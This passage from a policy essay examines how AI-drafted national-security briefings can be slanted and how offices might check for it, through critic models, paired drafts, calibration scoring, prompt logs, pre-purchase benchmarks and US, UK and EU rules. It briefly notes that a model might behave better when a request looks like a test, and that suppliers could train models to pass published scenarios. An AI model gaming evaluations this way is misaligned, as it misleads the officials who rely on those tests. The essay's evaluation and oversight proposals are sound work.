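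The note takes a minute or two and is mainly useful for showing how far the reader's view moved. It probably won't stop a draft from persuading its reader. In the Anthropic trial, 60 percent of analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. The note may help more if officials know in advance that they will have to explain any change of view. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment by Philip Tetlock in which people made fewer errors in explaining others' behaviour if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their explanations.

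Recording an estimate can also make an official stubborn. People are more likely to persist with a failing course of action when they feel a need to justify it to others, so the estimate should stay private. It is also of little use if the official knows nothing about the subject or if the question came from the draft. An official who records the chance of a landing may still never ask whether aircraft could do the escort's job.

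### A second model as critic

A staff could also give the file to a second model and ask for the strongest case against the draft. The best argument for AI as a remedy is that a model can produce dissent in about a minute and has no career to lose. The CIA analyst who concluded that Curveball had lied was later asked to leave his centre. An office can also ask a model for a contrary case every day without looking disloyal.

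Officials sometimes need a way to raise an option that no department will sponsor. George's 1972 article cites Destler's account of how Nixon came to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted the weapons, but neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would accept the political damage of recommending a change. A White House order for a study of the options helped get the issue to Nixon. A model could write up such an option before anyone had to sign it, but someone would still have to present it to the president.

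Models can argue the other side. The six that Pradhan and colleagues tested argued at nearly full strength for whichever position the user requested. In the conspiracy experiments, an immediate rebuttal more than reversed the AI's effect on participants' beliefs, but the participants were members of the public and the rebuttal corrected specific false claims.

A model can generate the critic's page with little effort, but staff need time to check it. If they give the main draft five rounds of edits and the critic's page none, the official has to weigh a carefully checked argument against evidence that may be invented. The official also has to read twice as much. In the workshop behind Chivvis and Kavanagh's essay, experts discussed using a hypothetical AI adviser during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They immediately wanted to know how the adviser worked before relying on its advice, and finding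 out would take up more time in a real crisis.

A critic model that sees only the draft can't recover what the draft omits. It might flag the lack of a figure for ships in port last year, but it would need the file to find that figure. A forceful critique can also mislead. If the file supports a 90 percent chance of an attack, a draft and a critique that are equally forceful may leave the official thinking that the chances are about even. A model instructed to disagree is a devil's advocate, with the weakness Nemeth describes. A model from another supplier might be closer to a real dissenter if it reads the file without an assigned side and reaches a different conclusion.

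### Paired drafts from opposite prompts

Paired drafts mainly help the editor. One model writes two drafts from the same cables, one making the best honest case for an action and the other making the best honest case against it. The editor looks for facts that appear in only one draft and for facts that the two drafts describe differently. In the Tessen case, one draft would probably emphasize the fourteen ships and the other last year's thirteen, and the editor could put both figures in the final brief.

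Evidence from Giannouris and colleagues suggests that this can work. They measured slant with paired summaries, which showed changes in order and wording that a check for missing facts would have missed.

The second draft takes a minute to generate, and comparing two one-page drafts might take an editor half an hour. An editor can spend that long on a decision about an escort but not on every item in a daily brief. The comparison can't reveal a slant that both drafts share or a fact that neither mentions. Both prompts ask about the escort, so neither draft would necessarily mention the patrol aircraft. An editor could also apply the check too mechanically and give weak and strong evidence equal space.

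### Scoring past drafts

Calibration scores can show whether an office's drafts are too alarming, but only if the office has enough forecasts. Suppose a model gives events an 80 percent chance and 70 percent of them happen. With 20 forecasts, a well-calibrated model would do at least that badly about one time in five, so the office couldn't draw a conclusion. With 100 forecasts, a result that bad would happen only about one time in a hundred.

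An office that finds a consistent error can correct for it. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Canadian analysts' forecasts were too cautious and a simple statistical adjustment removed much of the bias. The same method could correct the forecasts of a model that overstates threats. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that agencies should combine forecasting methods with the structured techniques they already use.

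Writing a forecast that someone can check later takes a few minutes per brief, and someone has to record the outcomes. The bigger problem is delay, because an office that makes two checkable forecasts a week needs almost a year to collect 100. If the supplier updates the model in that time, the old scores may no longer apply. Some warnings also can't be scored fairly. If the escort sails and Ardia stays in port, the forecast of a landing may have been wrong, or the escort may have prevented the landing.

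A model could score well on the calibration of its probabilities and still slant a briefing by choosing vivid facts, omitting options, or covering threats far more often than opportunities.

### Logs of prompts and edits

A log records the prompt, the source files, the model's version and each later edit. A reviewer could see whether the officer had asked for a summary or for "the case for acting this week", and whether a person or the model had removed a caveat. In the case of the Chinese ship, an attached log would have shown commanders that the report's main finding came from a chatbot. British analysts already keep an audit version of each paper, so the practice would not be entirely new.

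Software can record all this at almost no cost, but people have to read the logs, so an office might check only a sample. If 10 of 200 papers came from slanted prompts, a reviewer who read the logs for 20 papers chosen at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 10.

Logging prompts for review might deter a careful officer from slanting a paper, but most slanted papers would still get through, and the reviewer might read the log only after the decision. A log also can't reveal a slant that comes from the model's training, because the prompt would look innocent. If officers fear that their prompts will leak or count against them, they may use an unrecorded tool, or try a blunt prompt elsewhere and then enter a bland one for the record.

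### Tests before buying

An office can also test a model for slant before any official depends on it. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* shows how this might work. Its scenarios cover escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and its researchers ran them first with unnamed countries and then with real ones, which gave 66,473 observations. When the only choices were to escalate or not, a small Llama model recommended force about 45 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 17 percent. Both models are now old, but the gap shows how much the choice of supplier can matter.

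The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, so it wouldn't show how a model slants prose. A test before purchase would also need drafts written from the same facts, with and without a goal and with the countries' names swapped. It should include several kinds of request, because the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested looked alike when arguing assigned sides but differed sharply when forced to choose one.

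Experts might need several weeks to write good scenarios, but that work would serve every paper the model later drafts. The office should keep some scenarios secret, because a supplier could train its model to pass the published ones. A model might also behave better when a request looks like a test. A supplier's update can change the result, so the office would have to run the test again. In the US, the June 2026 memorandum requires companies to get approval for changes, a rule that *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) also describes. A good time to repeat the test would be when a company seeks that approval.

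### What governments require

The US government's rule on slant in the language models it buys does not bind national security systems. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" and developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments.

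Agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models, according to a Department of Energy acquisition letter (2026). The budget office's memorandum, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, requires agencies to get enough information from the vendor to judge whether a model complies. That could leave the vendor doing most of the testing. *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that agencies are only "encouraged" to follow the memorandum for national security systems.

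Even if the rule applied in full, it would cover only part of the problem. A model that dropped the caveat about a single informant would probably break the truth-seeking principle, but one that made every border dispute sound urgent might break neither that principle nor the neutrality principle, because sounding alarmed isn't ideological. The neutrality principle also exempts judgments that the user's prompt asks for, so an officer could still request a one-sided case for a strike.

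The 2024 framework had stricter testing rules for national security, but they probably lapsed with it in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that the new memorandum orders agencies to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries, which is a different problem from slant. The policy ordered by the memorandum includes a classified annex, so agencies may have testing duties that the public can't see.

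The evaluations of finished papers under Directive 203 should cover papers that AI helped draft. But no published US rule appears to require an agency to test a drafting model for slant, keep its prompts or commission a rival draft.

Britain's published rules have a similar gap. Hughes and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the office producing an assessment is responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of its AI methods. They recommended an accreditation scheme in which each organisation would test systems for its own tasks and outside experts would check its procedures. There is no public sign that the scheme has become a requirement.

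The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not require a German or French ministry to test a model it bought only to draft defence briefings, although national or classified rules might.
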